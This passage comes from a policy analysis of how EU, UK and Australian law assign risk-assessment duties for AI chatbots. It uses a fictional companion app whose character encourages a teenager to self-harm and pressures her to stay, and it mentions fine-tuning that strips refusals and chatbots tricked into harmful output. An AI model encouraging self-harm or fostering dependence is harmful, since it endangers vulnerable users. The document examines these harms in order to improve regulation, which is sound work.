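Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), an early draft of the same paper, also included misuse for terrorism and cybersecurity among its examples. Both are close to risks named in the Code. The final version omits them and so tests the AI Act mostly where the Act is weakest, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion that the DSA is better at identifying systemic risk. The DSA recognises a wider range of harms, but only from services the Commission has designated.

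### The case for a narrow focus

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter defended a narrow scope in a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, because the AI Act's definition concerns risks specific to the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

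Their argument about the definition is sound, and there are also practical reasons for a narrow scope. The experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A unit of that size could read a dozen companies' test results closely, but probably not hundreds of reports on subjects ranging from bioweapons to electricity use. Broader duties would also make costs harder for companies to predict.

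Severity is another reason. A company can correct a wrong polling date and pay compensation for a false accusation, but neither remedy helps much after an epidemic. The four named risks also depend heavily on what the model can do, so its developer is in a good position to test for them before release. Whether a chatbot harms a lonely teenager depends more on the product around the model, including the chatbot's character, its memory and how strongly it encourages the user to keep talking.

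Even Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may reasonably limit Article 55 to certain models, for example to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement. They object to building that limit into the definition of systemic risk, because this implies that less advanced models can't cause it. That criticism is persuasive. Requiring all signatories to test for the four named risks makes sense, but it doesn't follow that a provider should be able to leave a serious harm out of its assessment because older models cause it too.

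The narrow focus matters more because other laws don't reliably cover the rest. The DSA's risk duty, for example, doesn't reach a standalone companion app. If the app runs on a mid-sized model below the AI Act's threshold, that law normally doesn't require a systemic-risk assessment either, even if many teenagers use the app every night.

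## Who should assess risk between the model and the application?

A companion app and the model that writes its replies often belong to different companies. The DSA and the OSA place their duties on whoever runs the service, which works well enough when OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own model. But thousands of services may use the same model, and most of the companies running them had no part in training it. In that case, neither the model provider nor the app company has all the information needed for a good risk assessment.

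### Following one failure through the chain

Pocketfriend is a fictional companion app with a single character, Robin. The start-up behind it has nine employees and rents its model from a large provider. The app has 300,000 users in the EU and the UK, many of them teenagers. The start-up gives Robin standing instructions to be warm, remember everything and never step out of character. One night a fifteen-year-old who has been talking to Robin for three hours says she wants to hurt herself, and Robin encourages her.

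The chain can also include a site that distributes models and people who alter the weights they download from it:

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model, what its tests found, and patterns across its customers | The model and its filters, and who may rent it |
| Downstream provider | Who its users are, how long they stay and what they complain about | The character, memory, age limits and extra filters, and which model it rents |
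| Distribution site | What people upload, how they describe it and how often others download it | Its terms, its listings and its users' accounts |
| Someone who alters downloaded weights | What they changed, and usually why | Anything about their own copy |

Suppose the model provider had tested for self-harm before release, and the model had suggested a helpline in all 10,000 conversations with distressed users. Those conversations were short and used the provider's own instructions. The start-up knew that Robin had to stay in character and that some users talked for hours, but its staff had only tried Robin for ten minutes at a time.

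The start-up was better placed to find the problem, because it had the finished product and could have paid someone to pose as an unhappy teenager for an evening. The provider could have tested an invented companion character, since companion apps are an obvious use of its model, but it couldn't have tested Robin's exact instructions before the start-up wrote them. After launch, the provider could compare its customers' apps and might notice that companion apps fail more often than homework helpers, a pattern no single app company can see. Its contracts and privacy law determine whether it may make that comparison.

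The start-up could probably make the quickest fix by rewriting its instructions to the model that afternoon. If the model itself becomes too agreeable in long conversations, the start-up can only add filters, shorten the conversations or rent a different model. The provider can retrain the model, which would also help other apps that have the same problem but whose developers haven't noticed it.

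Current law requires neither company to look for this failure. Pocketfriend is a standalone chatbot, so it falls outside the OSA and the DSA's risk duty. Adding group chats would bring the start-up, but not the model provider, under the OSA. The AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerability in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban might cover Robin, but it doesn't require testing. If the model is among the most capable, its provider has the Article 55 duties, though it could argue that self-harm isn't specific to advanced models.

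### What the model provider must tell the app company

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. It applies to many more models than Article 55. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, among other kinds of output. This computing threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk.

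The documentation must give the start-up a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", while protecting trade secrets. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its size, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex doesn't mention safety-test results. A provider that knew its model became too agreeable after two hours would arguably have to disclose this as a limitation, but one that had never run a two-hour test would have nothing to disclose.

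Article 53 also doesn't require the start-up to report Robin's failure to the model provider, so the provider may never learn that other customers need a warning.

Many providers of open-weight models don't have to supply this documentation, because the Act exempts models released under free and open-source licences if the provider publishes the weights and information about how the model works. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that models with systemic risk can't use the exemption, and that a provider loses it by charging for commercial use. The exemption makes some sense, since a developer that publishes weights may not know who has downloaded them. But a start-up can download the weights without knowing how the model behaves with a distressed teenager.

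### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

If the start-up retrains the model to make Robin more affectionate, it usually doesn't take on a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the Commission limits the start-up's duties to documenting the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the Commission has set fixed thresholds for companies that can't know or estimate the original figure.

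For a model with 200 billion weights that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third is 4 × 10²⁴. If the start-up retrains all the weights on 100 million tokens of affectionate conversation, it needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰

This is a hundred-thousandth of the original training. The start-up would have to do more than 33,000 times as much retraining to pass the threshold, yet a small amount can weaken a model's safeguards.

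In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the rule by saying that companies making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened". That is reasonable for a business that teaches a model the names of its products. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and the rule treats that business the same as someone who trains a model to stop refusing requests for abuse images. Slaughter and May describe the one-third figure as indicative and say the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission may therefore be able to treat a small but dangerous change as significant, although its FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect this.

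### Australia's 2024 standard

Australia has gone further than the EU or the UK in assigning online-safety duties to different parts of the chain. Its regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, wrote binding rules for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many apps, websites and AI services. These rules, an industry standard called *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024), took effect on 22 December 2024 and cover child sexual exploitation, the promotion of terrorism, serious crime and violence, and some drug-related material.

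A company that has to assess a service's risks must do so in the six months before it launches the service in Australia, and again before any material change unless the change won't increase the risk. Qualified people must carry out the assessment under a written plan that accounts for how the service is likely to change. The company then places the service in Tier 1, 2 or 3 for high, moderate or low risk, and the tier determines its other duties. A company can instead skip the assessment and accept Tier 1.

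The standard deals separately with three kinds of AI business:

- A *high impact generative AI* service lets people produce material with a model and could generate explicit depictions of actual sex or material that Australian law would refuse to classify. A service avoids this category if its controls make the risk "immaterial".
- A *model distribution platform* lets users upload models, and making models available is one of its purposes.
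- An *enterprise* service includes a company that supplies trained models for other businesses to build into their products.

None of the three has to do a routine risk assessment. eSafety has already placed the enterprise service in Tier 3 and given the other two fixed duties, but those two must still assess risk before a material change that could increase it.

A high impact service must prevent its AI from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, test its models regularly, fix the problems it finds, and make its outputs distinguishable. It must also be able to detect child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs. These duties apply regardless of user numbers, but a service that averages a million or more monthly users in Australia must also invest in better safety technology.

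A company that rents its model can't inspect the training data, so a note in the standard says that providers without enough visibility or control must rely on whatever other measures are available. But the standard does little to make the model's developer, which does have control, help them. eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) confirms that "upstream model developers" are in Tier 3, where they mainly have to answer the regulator's requests for documents and notify it of certain changes. If the same developer runs a public chatbot, the standard treats the chatbot as a separate service with its own duties.

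Many chatbots still need a risk assessment because of the test of "immaterial" risk. eSafety considers the consequences of generating such material almost always significant, so a service can meet the test only if the likelihood of generating it is very low. A chatbot company that claims to meet the test must assess its service under the ordinary rules and show eSafety the assessment on request. The standard instead gives instructions to the services it treats as most dangerous.

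### Enforcement against apps and distribution sites

The clearest results so far concern "nudify" services, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose three services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and offered options such as "schoolgirl" images. According to eSafety, the company withdrew the services from Australia. They later returned under a new owner, with compulsory age checks and other safeguards (eSafety (2026)). This is a respectable result for a regulator dealing with a foreign company, though age checks do more to protect children who might use a nudify service than to protect the people in the photographs.

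eSafety also approached Hugging Face, because Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face changed its terms to require every account holder to minimise this risk in the models they upload. If it doesn't enforce those terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The person who uploads a model now has a duty by contract, even though the standard doesn't regulate that person directly.

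In 2025 letters released by eSafety (2026), GitHub, a site where programmers share code, objected that its file-size limits make it unsuitable for distributing models. eSafety replied that distributing models need only be "a" purpose of the site, and that being unsuitable for uploads is different from forbidding them. It also cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that research had linked to child abuse images. eSafety wrote that the original might no longer be on GitHub, but the same or substantially the same model was still there.

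GitHub's better argument was that because it doesn't run the models, it can't detect how people misuse them. This is a good reason not to make a distribution site monitor use, but a weaker reason to leave a model up after someone has reported it, since a site can remove a file without running it.

### Would Australian law cover Robin?

The 2024 standard's harms don't include encouraging self-harm in itself, but Australian codes in force since March 2026 protect children from self-harm material. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) generally requires high impact generative AI services, but not model distribution platforms, to assess their risk. Squire Patton Boggs' *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* describes a general requirement to assess the risk of children accessing such material and take "reasonable" steps to prevent it.

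On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which covers AI chatbots and carries penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). Companies will have to write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The lower house amended the bill to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). Robin is a fair example of such a chatbot.

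The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), listed encouragement of self-harm as seriously harmful. It placed the duty on anyone who provides a service or is "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of it. The start-up clearly qualifies. The model provider can cut Pocketfriend off, but that probably isn't day-to-day control. The provider might still owe a duty for its own rental business, because the draft covers designated internet services, which include that kind of business under the 2024 standard.

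An earlier policy paper, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), proposed that each company's obligations depend partly on its "opportunity to address risks in the chain". The principle is sensible, but a regulator would still have to decide what it requires of a company that rents out a model.

### Three ways to divide the duty

**The service alone.** The best argument for giving the start-up the whole duty is that it created the circumstances of the harm. It invented Robin, sold the app to teenagers and told the model never to step out of character. Under this option, the public and the regulator also know whom to hold responsible, and a developer that publishes weights takes on no new burden.

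However, nine people may not be able to test a large model well, and they can't fix a model they rent. The approach also wastes effort. If 2,000 companies rent the same model and each runs 1,000 tests without a failure, each can only conclude that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Their two million tests combined would lower that bound to 1.5 in a million only if all their products behaved alike. The products behave differently because each has its own instructions, so the combined tests would reveal much more about the shared model than about Robin.

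One option is to make the model provider alone assess risk. A single correction to the model can protect the users of thousands of apps, and a regulator has far fewer companies to supervise. The case for testing before release is especially strong for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

A model provider doesn't know every product its customers will build. If it alone were responsible for the risks, it would have good reason to restrict every product as tightly as a companion app for teenagers, even a hospital tool that needs to give frank answers about overdoses. The burden would be worst for open-weight developers because they can't monitor how people use downloaded copies. For them, a duty to prevent all later misuse would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A duty to test the model and check how easily retraining removes its safeguards would be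 much more manageable.

The model provider and the application developer could both assess risk and share information. This option most closely matches what each party can see and change, and sharing information about a failure in one app would help protect the users of others. The strongest objection is that each party may leave a risk for the other to handle. For example, the start-up may assume that the provider tested for self-harm, while the provider assumes that the start-up tested its own character. Sharing also costs money and may expose trade secrets, users' conversations or instructions for getting around a safeguard.

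Sharing is still the best of the three, provided the law specifies who does what. The start-up should have the full duty to assess Pocketfriend, including long conversations, and shouldn't be able to use the provider's tests as an excuse. The provider should test for harms likely to appear in many products, tell customers when its safeguards fail, and investigate the failures they report. A nine-person company could manage a short report about Robin, but it shouldn't have to write a study of the underlying model.

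A developer that releases open weights should test the model first and publish a summary of the results, in more depth for a powerful model than for a student's small experiment. A start-up that runs downloaded weights should take on more of the duty than one that rents access to a model, because it can retrain the model itself. Anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and offers the altered model to others should have to disclose the change, however little computing power it took. If a teenager runs that model on her own computer, there is no service provider to assess the risk, and the company that hosted the download may be the last one that could have reduced it.

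## How does the UK plan to extend its duties to AI chatbots?

The British government plans to apply the OSA's duties on illegal content to chatbots that now fall outside the Act. Parliament gave ministers the power to do this in April 2026, and on 8 December the government began consulting on how to use it. The power covers only illegal content and crime, so a companion app might have to assess whether its chatbot could encourage suicide, but not whether teenagers are becoming dependent on it.

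### Ofcom's case against X

The gap in the Act became obvious when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It could do this because X is a user-to-user service. But it decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app, because the Act doesn't regulate every chatbot, as CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains. Ofcom could therefore demand a proper risk assessment for Grok on X but not for the standalone app, even though both could produce the same image.

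Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, still reports no findings after nine months. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and, for now, stopped examining whether X met its duties to children. It had identified a flaw that sometimes let accounts without age verification reach pornography on X, but the flaw wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and X corrected it.

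Ofcom still has to decide whether X's illegal content risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient", and whether X did enough to prevent intimate image abuse and child abuse images. If it has reasonable grounds to believe X failed, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom planned to publish another update before the end of 2026. A decision against X would show other platforms how thoroughly to assess a built-in image generator, but it wouldn't give xAI any new duties for its separate app.

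### What ministers can change

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, added section 216A to the OSA. Under this section, the Secretary of State can amend almost any provision of the OSA by regulations, but only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from:

- illegal content that AI generates;
- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

The reference to priority offences matters because someone can use lawful output to commit a crime. For example, a fraudster could ask a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and use it to trick pensioners, though the letter itself may not look illegal.

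An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only a small part of it does. The definition covers ChatGPT and the companion app Pocketfriend, as well as a supermarket's help desk and an online word processor with a button for rewriting paragraphs. It probably also covers the service through which a model provider rents its model to Pocketfriend, so ministers could place duties on both companies. Published weights are harder to fit into the definition, because no internet service generates the content when someone runs a downloaded model on her own computer.

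Ministers can exempt some kinds of service covered by the definition, write different rules for others, or set thresholds. A threshold based on user numbers would spare small companies, but the OSA's existing duties rightly apply regardless of size. Pocketfriend has only 300,000 users in the EU and the UK, but it is probably riskier for them than a supermarket's help desk is for its 5 million.

The regulations can also cover foreign companies whose services have links with the UK. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a service has such links if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its illegal AI content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

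Section 216A lists parts of the OSA that ministers can copy or adapt for AI services. Pocketfriend, whose character is called Robin, shows what they might mean in practice:

| Part of the OSA | What it could mean for Pocketfriend |
|---|---|
| Illegal content risk assessment and safety duties | Test whether Robin encourages suicide, and reduce the risk |
| Reporting and complaints | Give users a way to report what Robin wrote |
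| Reporting of child sexual abuse content | Report such content if Robin generates it |
| Fraudulent advertising | Keep scams out of any advertisements in the app |
| Ofcom's Register of Risks and Risk Profiles | Take account of Ofcom's research on which chatbot features lead to which crimes |
| Ofcom's powers to demand information and impose fines | Hand over test results, and pay if the safeguards are inadequate |

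The regulations could be stricter for AI services than the OSA is for platforms. Some of the OSA's duties apply only to priority illegal content, but ministers can extend the equivalent duties for AI services to all illegal AI content.

Section 216A also lets ministers settle whether the safety duties cover what a provider's own chatbot writes, which Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions. The section's definition of illegal AI-generated content doesn't require the content to come from users, so regulations could cover Robin even though the start-up's own staff invented the character.

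### The December consultation

The consultation is open for seven weeks, until 26 January 2027. The government is seeking views on which services the law should cover and what those services should have to do, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the culture and digital ministry. The services under consideration include generators of images, video and audio, and "tools that act on a user's behalf", which seems to describe AI agents.

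The government has already decided on the basic duty, which will require providers to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and then reduce that risk. They will face the same maximum fines as platforms. The government expects to lay the regulations before Parliament in 2027. It has separately set up a taskforce to recommend how companies should label AI content.

An illegal content assessment suits image generators best. A moderator can usually recognise a child abuse image or a fake nude from the picture and the request that produced it. The provider can also count how many forbidden requests its model fulfils.

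Agents are further from anything Ofcom has regulated under the OSA. An agent might open forty bank accounts in false names for a fraudster. Each application may look ordinary, and the agent may never write anything that anyone would call illegal content. The provider would have to examine what its agent did across the whole task. Ministers could require this under the part of section 216A about facilitating offences, but a duty limited to illegal content would miss the fraud.

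### Why the duties can't simply be copied

The government argues in its memorandum that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media, so ministers should be able to set "more tailored duties" for them. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, nevertheless described the duties in terms better suited to social media when she told the House of Commons in April that chatbots such as Grok would have to "proactively remove" illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). X can remove an image that someone has posted, but in a private conversation with a chatbot the user has already seen the answer, so the provider has to stop the model from giving it.

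Intent is a more serious difficulty, because the relevant state of mind under the OSA is that of whoever controls the bot. If Robin encouraged a girl to kill herself without the start-up intending it, Robin's words might not be an offence. Regulations that copied the existing duties word for word could therefore fail to cover some content that encourages suicide, even though DCMS gives such content as a reason for acting.

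Ministers could fix this using section 216A, which lets them amend any provision of the OSA that mentions a bot, including the rule about whose state of mind counts. They could replace that rule with a test of whether a person who deliberately sent the same words would commit a crime. This would be sensible for a safety duty because it would require the start-up to prevent the message without accusing its staff of a crime. But if ministers stretched the meaning of "illegal" much further, a company could argue in court that they had gone beyond the purposes of the power.

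When the government announced its plan, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that every adjustment of this kind makes a long Act longer. Jeremy Wright, who was the minister responsible when the government first proposed the online safety regime, prefers a general duty of care to detailed lists. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that such a list goes out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

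However, a general duty has its own problem, which the law professor Lorna Woods described at the same hearing. She had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions than it has. Its codes concentrate on measures that the OSA specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. If the new regulations mention complaints and takedown but not testing before release, Ofcom may well focus its codes on complaints and takedown. The regulations could usefully name a few chatbot methods, including tests of long conversations, and leave the details to Ofcom.

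### Baroness Kidron's risk assessment

The government chose its approach over two proposals from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and founder of the children's charity 5Rights. One dealt only with child sexual abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the Act created an offence for AI models optimised to create such images. Kidron was concerned about general-purpose models, which can produce the images without being designed to.

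Her Amendment 209, printed in full in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would have required every online service provider to assess how likely it was that someone would use its service to create child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it, either to Ofcom or, if the OSA didn't cover the service, to the National Crime Agency. It would then have had 14 days to agree on steps to reduce the risk. The maximum penalty would have been the same as under the OSA.

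This was close to what a model provider needs to do, and it didn't depend on whether users could share content. But the drafting set no minimum level of risk, so almost every capable image generator would have had to report within two days. It also set penalties for failing to agree or carry out the steps, but not for failing to do the assessment. A company outside the OSA that never looked for a risk would have had nothing to report.

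The House of Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The government published its own plan for section 216A the same day.

### The vote for a criminal offence

Kidron briefly had more success with a set of proposed criminal offences for unsafe chatbots. On 18 March the Lords backed her proposal on terrorism and national security by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC. Kidron had told the House about tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting.

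The amendment, which Hansard reproduces, would have made it a crime to:

- create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, including content that promotes terrorism or offers tactics for "real world violence";
- create or supply a chatbot that nobody has assessed for that risk;
- identify the risk and release the chatbot without taking steps against it.

The offence carried a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because it covered creating a chatbot as well as supplying one, it could have applied to a developer that only published a chat model's weights. Section 216A is about internet services, so it is less suited to such a developer.

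The offence of supplying a chatbot that produces forbidden content was much too broad. It applied even if the company didn't know about the content and hadn't been careless. A developer could run 10,000 tests without a failure, release the model, and still commit a crime when someone tricked it into suggesting a target. "Tactics" for violence might include help with writing a thriller or an essay about a siege. The offences of skipping the assessment and ignoring its results were easier to justify, because a careful company could avoid committing them.

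The Lords also approved the government's power that evening, by 83 votes to 64, so the bill contained both approaches for a few weeks. The Commons then removed Kidron's offences. The government instead offered a duty to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of the year, which Kidron called "process not action" on 16 April, according to Hansard. Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that the two sides had the same aim and disagreed only about what would be effective and enforceable. The Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the offences, according to UK Parliament.

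The progress report is due by 31 December 2026. The government could have avoided the report by laying draft regulations before then, but it doesn't expect to lay them until 2027.

### Do ministers have too much power?

Kidron objected that section 216A would let one person in one department change everything Parliament had spent years debating. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it a "sweeping, open-ended Henry VIII power", according to Hansard. A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without passing another one.

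The complaint is partly right. Ministers can redefine what counts as a regulated service, decide who is exempt and rewrite the rule about intent. Both Houses must approve draft regulations before they become law, but members can't normally amend them. Members who like the duties on image generators but dislike an exemption for small companion apps, for example, have to accept or reject the whole package, and Parliament very rarely rejects regulations.

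Still, the power is narrower than Kidron suggested. Ministers can use it only for the two purposes in section 216A, and they can't change the OSA's definition of harm. Most of the duties they can impose are ones Parliament has already debated for platforms.

Kidron's point about uncertainty was stronger. She told the Lords that officials had described the wording as deliberately wide and intended to narrow it later, but couldn't guarantee what the final rules would cover. Parliament was voting on a power without knowing which chatbots it would regulate. The consultation should reduce that uncertainty, but only after Parliament has granted the power. Listing in the Act a few services that ministers had to include, such as standalone chatbots and image generators, would have answered much of the objection and still let ministers add new products.

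### Harm that isn't illegal

Robin could be bad for a teenager without writing anything illegal, for example by telling her every night that nobody else understands her and begging her to stay when she says she has homework. Clement-Jones criticised the government for leaving out chatbots that "mimic human relationships and foster emotional dependency". In March, 31 organisations and individuals made a similar objection and backed Kidron's alternative, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026).

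The government points out that two chatbots with similar risks can currently have different protections, and it wants families to have "the same protection from illegal content wherever it is". But under the reform, similar chatbots could still have different duties. A website where users create characters is a user-to-user service, so if children are likely to use it, it must assess lawful content that could harm them as well as illegal content. The list of duties in section 216A leaves out the children's risk assessment, so Pocketfriend would only have to assess illegal content, even if it used the same model as the website and had equally young users.

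The government's plan to ban under-16s from social media probably won't help. According to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a minister has said the ban will cover user-to-user platforms that let people post material and have an algorithm. Pocketfriend users can't post anything to other people, so the ban probably won't apply to it.

There is a reasonable case for starting with illegal content, because the law already defines it, however awkwardly, while there is no agreed measure of emotional dependence. A girl who talks to Robin for three hours a night may be lonely because of the app, or may use the app because she is lonely. Researchers can't yet tell which, so it would be unfair to imprison someone over the difference.

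That is a better argument against creating a new crime than against requiring a risk assessment, because a risk assessment can deal with uncertainty. Pocketfriend could report how many users under 18 talk to Robin for more than two hours a day, test what Robin says when these users try to leave, and change Robin's instructions if it pressures them to stay. The DSA already requires the largest services to consider mental well-being, and Australia's new law singles out chatbots that encourage dependence.

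### Will regulations be faster than a new Act?

The government took the power mainly so that it could move quickly. According to the memorandum, ministers could act after a consultation without "waiting for another suitable bill". They also didn't yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the Act. In February, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had promised powers to update online safety rules within months, according to Help Net Security's *UK sets course for stricter AI chatbot regulation*.

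Parliament approved the power less than two months after the government proposed it, but the government then took more than seven months to open the consultation. After the regulations pass, Ofcom may have to research the risks, write guidance and consult on codes. Ofcom has told a parliamentary committee that its legal duties limit how fast it can move. Smith thinks such delays are normal when a law leaves so much for the regulator to write.

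The OSA became law in October 2023, and its illegal-content duties took effect almost seventeen months later, on 17 March 2025. If Parliament approved the chatbot regulations in June 2027 and the same interval followed, the duties would begin around November 2028, nearly three years after the Grok images. Ofcom might be quicker this time because it can adapt its existing codes, and later changes should be faster still.

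Ministers could also shorten the wait by requiring risk assessments before the other duties take effect. A company can test how its chatbot answers a suicidal teenager before Ofcom finishes its code of practice, and Ofcom would write a better code if it could read the results first.

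## Have platform risk assessments worked well enough to copy?

Platform risk assessments have revealed a lot about how companies think about harm, but much less about whether their services have become safer. The first published assessments contained few measurements. Later ones cover more risks, including those from AI chatbots, but still offer little evidence that the safeguards work. The European Commission began fining companies for poor assessments in 2026, but its fines in May and July both concerned illegal goods, a risk that is far easier to test than a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

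### What the first assessments left out

In late 2024, major platforms published nineteen assessments of how they might contribute to systemic risks in the EU. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers these an important step because platforms had never had to publish such an account before. YouTube, for example, examined whether its features could contribute to addictive behaviour in children.

Many of the other companies wrote mainly about what their users post and much less about how they designed their services. Snap spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering how its disappearing messages, its map of users' locations or a feature that recommended adults to minors might add to the risk. Facebook and Instagram treated well-being as relevant to several kinds of risk but did not seriously examine whether their features encouraged harmful use.

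The companies also described safeguards without showing that they worked. TikTok cited a tool for setting daily screen-time limits, but neither its assessment nor the audit considered whether the limits helped. Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. The public assessment didn't mention this, either because its writers didn't know what their colleagues thought or because they left it out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants assessments to include user surveys and results from the experiments that product teams already run.

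A model provider would find it harder to write only about what users post, because its own model produces the answers. It could still make a similar mistake by testing for forbidden content and ignoring the product's design. For instance, Pocketfriend could report that its character Robin refuses to give instructions for self-harm, but leave out that Robin begs teenagers to stay when they try to leave. A model provider could also keep unfavourable results out of its public assessment as easily as TikTok did.

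### Ratings that outsiders can't check

Platforms usually rate the severity and probability of each risk before accounting for their safeguards, then give a "residual" rating for what remains. The Humboldt Institute's critique, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compares how social media companies did this in 2024. Snapchat used three levels of severity, Pinterest used four, Meta used five, and Google didn't use a scale. Meta considered which groups of people a harm affected, while X considered whether the harm could be undone. The same risk may therefore be rated medium on one service and high on another.

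Facebook initially rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After accounting for safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. Facebook's measures against child sexual abuse material may be that much stronger than its measures against the other two, but nobody can tell from the ratings.

TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how a rating can also hide an important risk. The company acknowledged that seeing many similar videos can harm people even if each video follows its rules, and it uses software to break up such sequences. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok rated this risk as part of a category that also included long hours of use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards.

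TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. These figures don't measure whether the software works, because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules. A teenager could still get five of those in a row about loneliness. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted the tools that users control, but not whether the tools helped.

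Broad ratings would mislead at least as much for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations but in 1 in 50 conversations with distressed teenagers, and that 1 in 1,000 of all conversations are with these teenagers. The overall rate is about 3 in 100,000, which might lead to a low risk rating even though the chatbot is dangerous for the teenagers.

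Chatbot companies should be easier to compare, however, because a regulator can put the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, whereas the feeds on TikTok and Clipfield are different for each user.

### Generative AI in the 2026 assessments

In 2025 most companies described AI as an emerging threat. A year later they discussed it under nearly every kind of harm, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform, warned that AI had made fake reviews harder to distinguish from real ones.

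X was less forthcoming about fake intimate images. It accepted that AI makes them cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed them as images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating it over Grok. In 2024, it had similarly described itself as part of a "multi-platform risk environment" in which bad actors misuse services. A company that runs only a chatbot can't blame other platforms for what its model writes, but it can still blame its users, as X did when people first used Grok to digitally undress women.

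The newer assessments contain more numbers, but these are often hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on TikTok. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if people posted 80 million, but only about a quarter if they posted 300 million.

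### Auditors who can object but not insist

The audits have improved in at least one respect, because some auditors are willing to contradict the company that pays them. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that the checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir describe.

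Pornhub's refusal also shows the limits of an audit. An auditor can't order a company to change anything, and only the Commission can penalize a company that receives a negative opinion.

This weakness would also apply to model providers. Their audits might be worse in the first few years, because auditors have lacked standard measures even for ordinary platforms. An auditor can check directly whether Pornhub verifies ages, but to judge whether OpenAI tested ChatGPT properly, it would have to decide how many long conversations were enough and whether the simulated teenagers in them behaved like real ones.

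### The Board's annual reports

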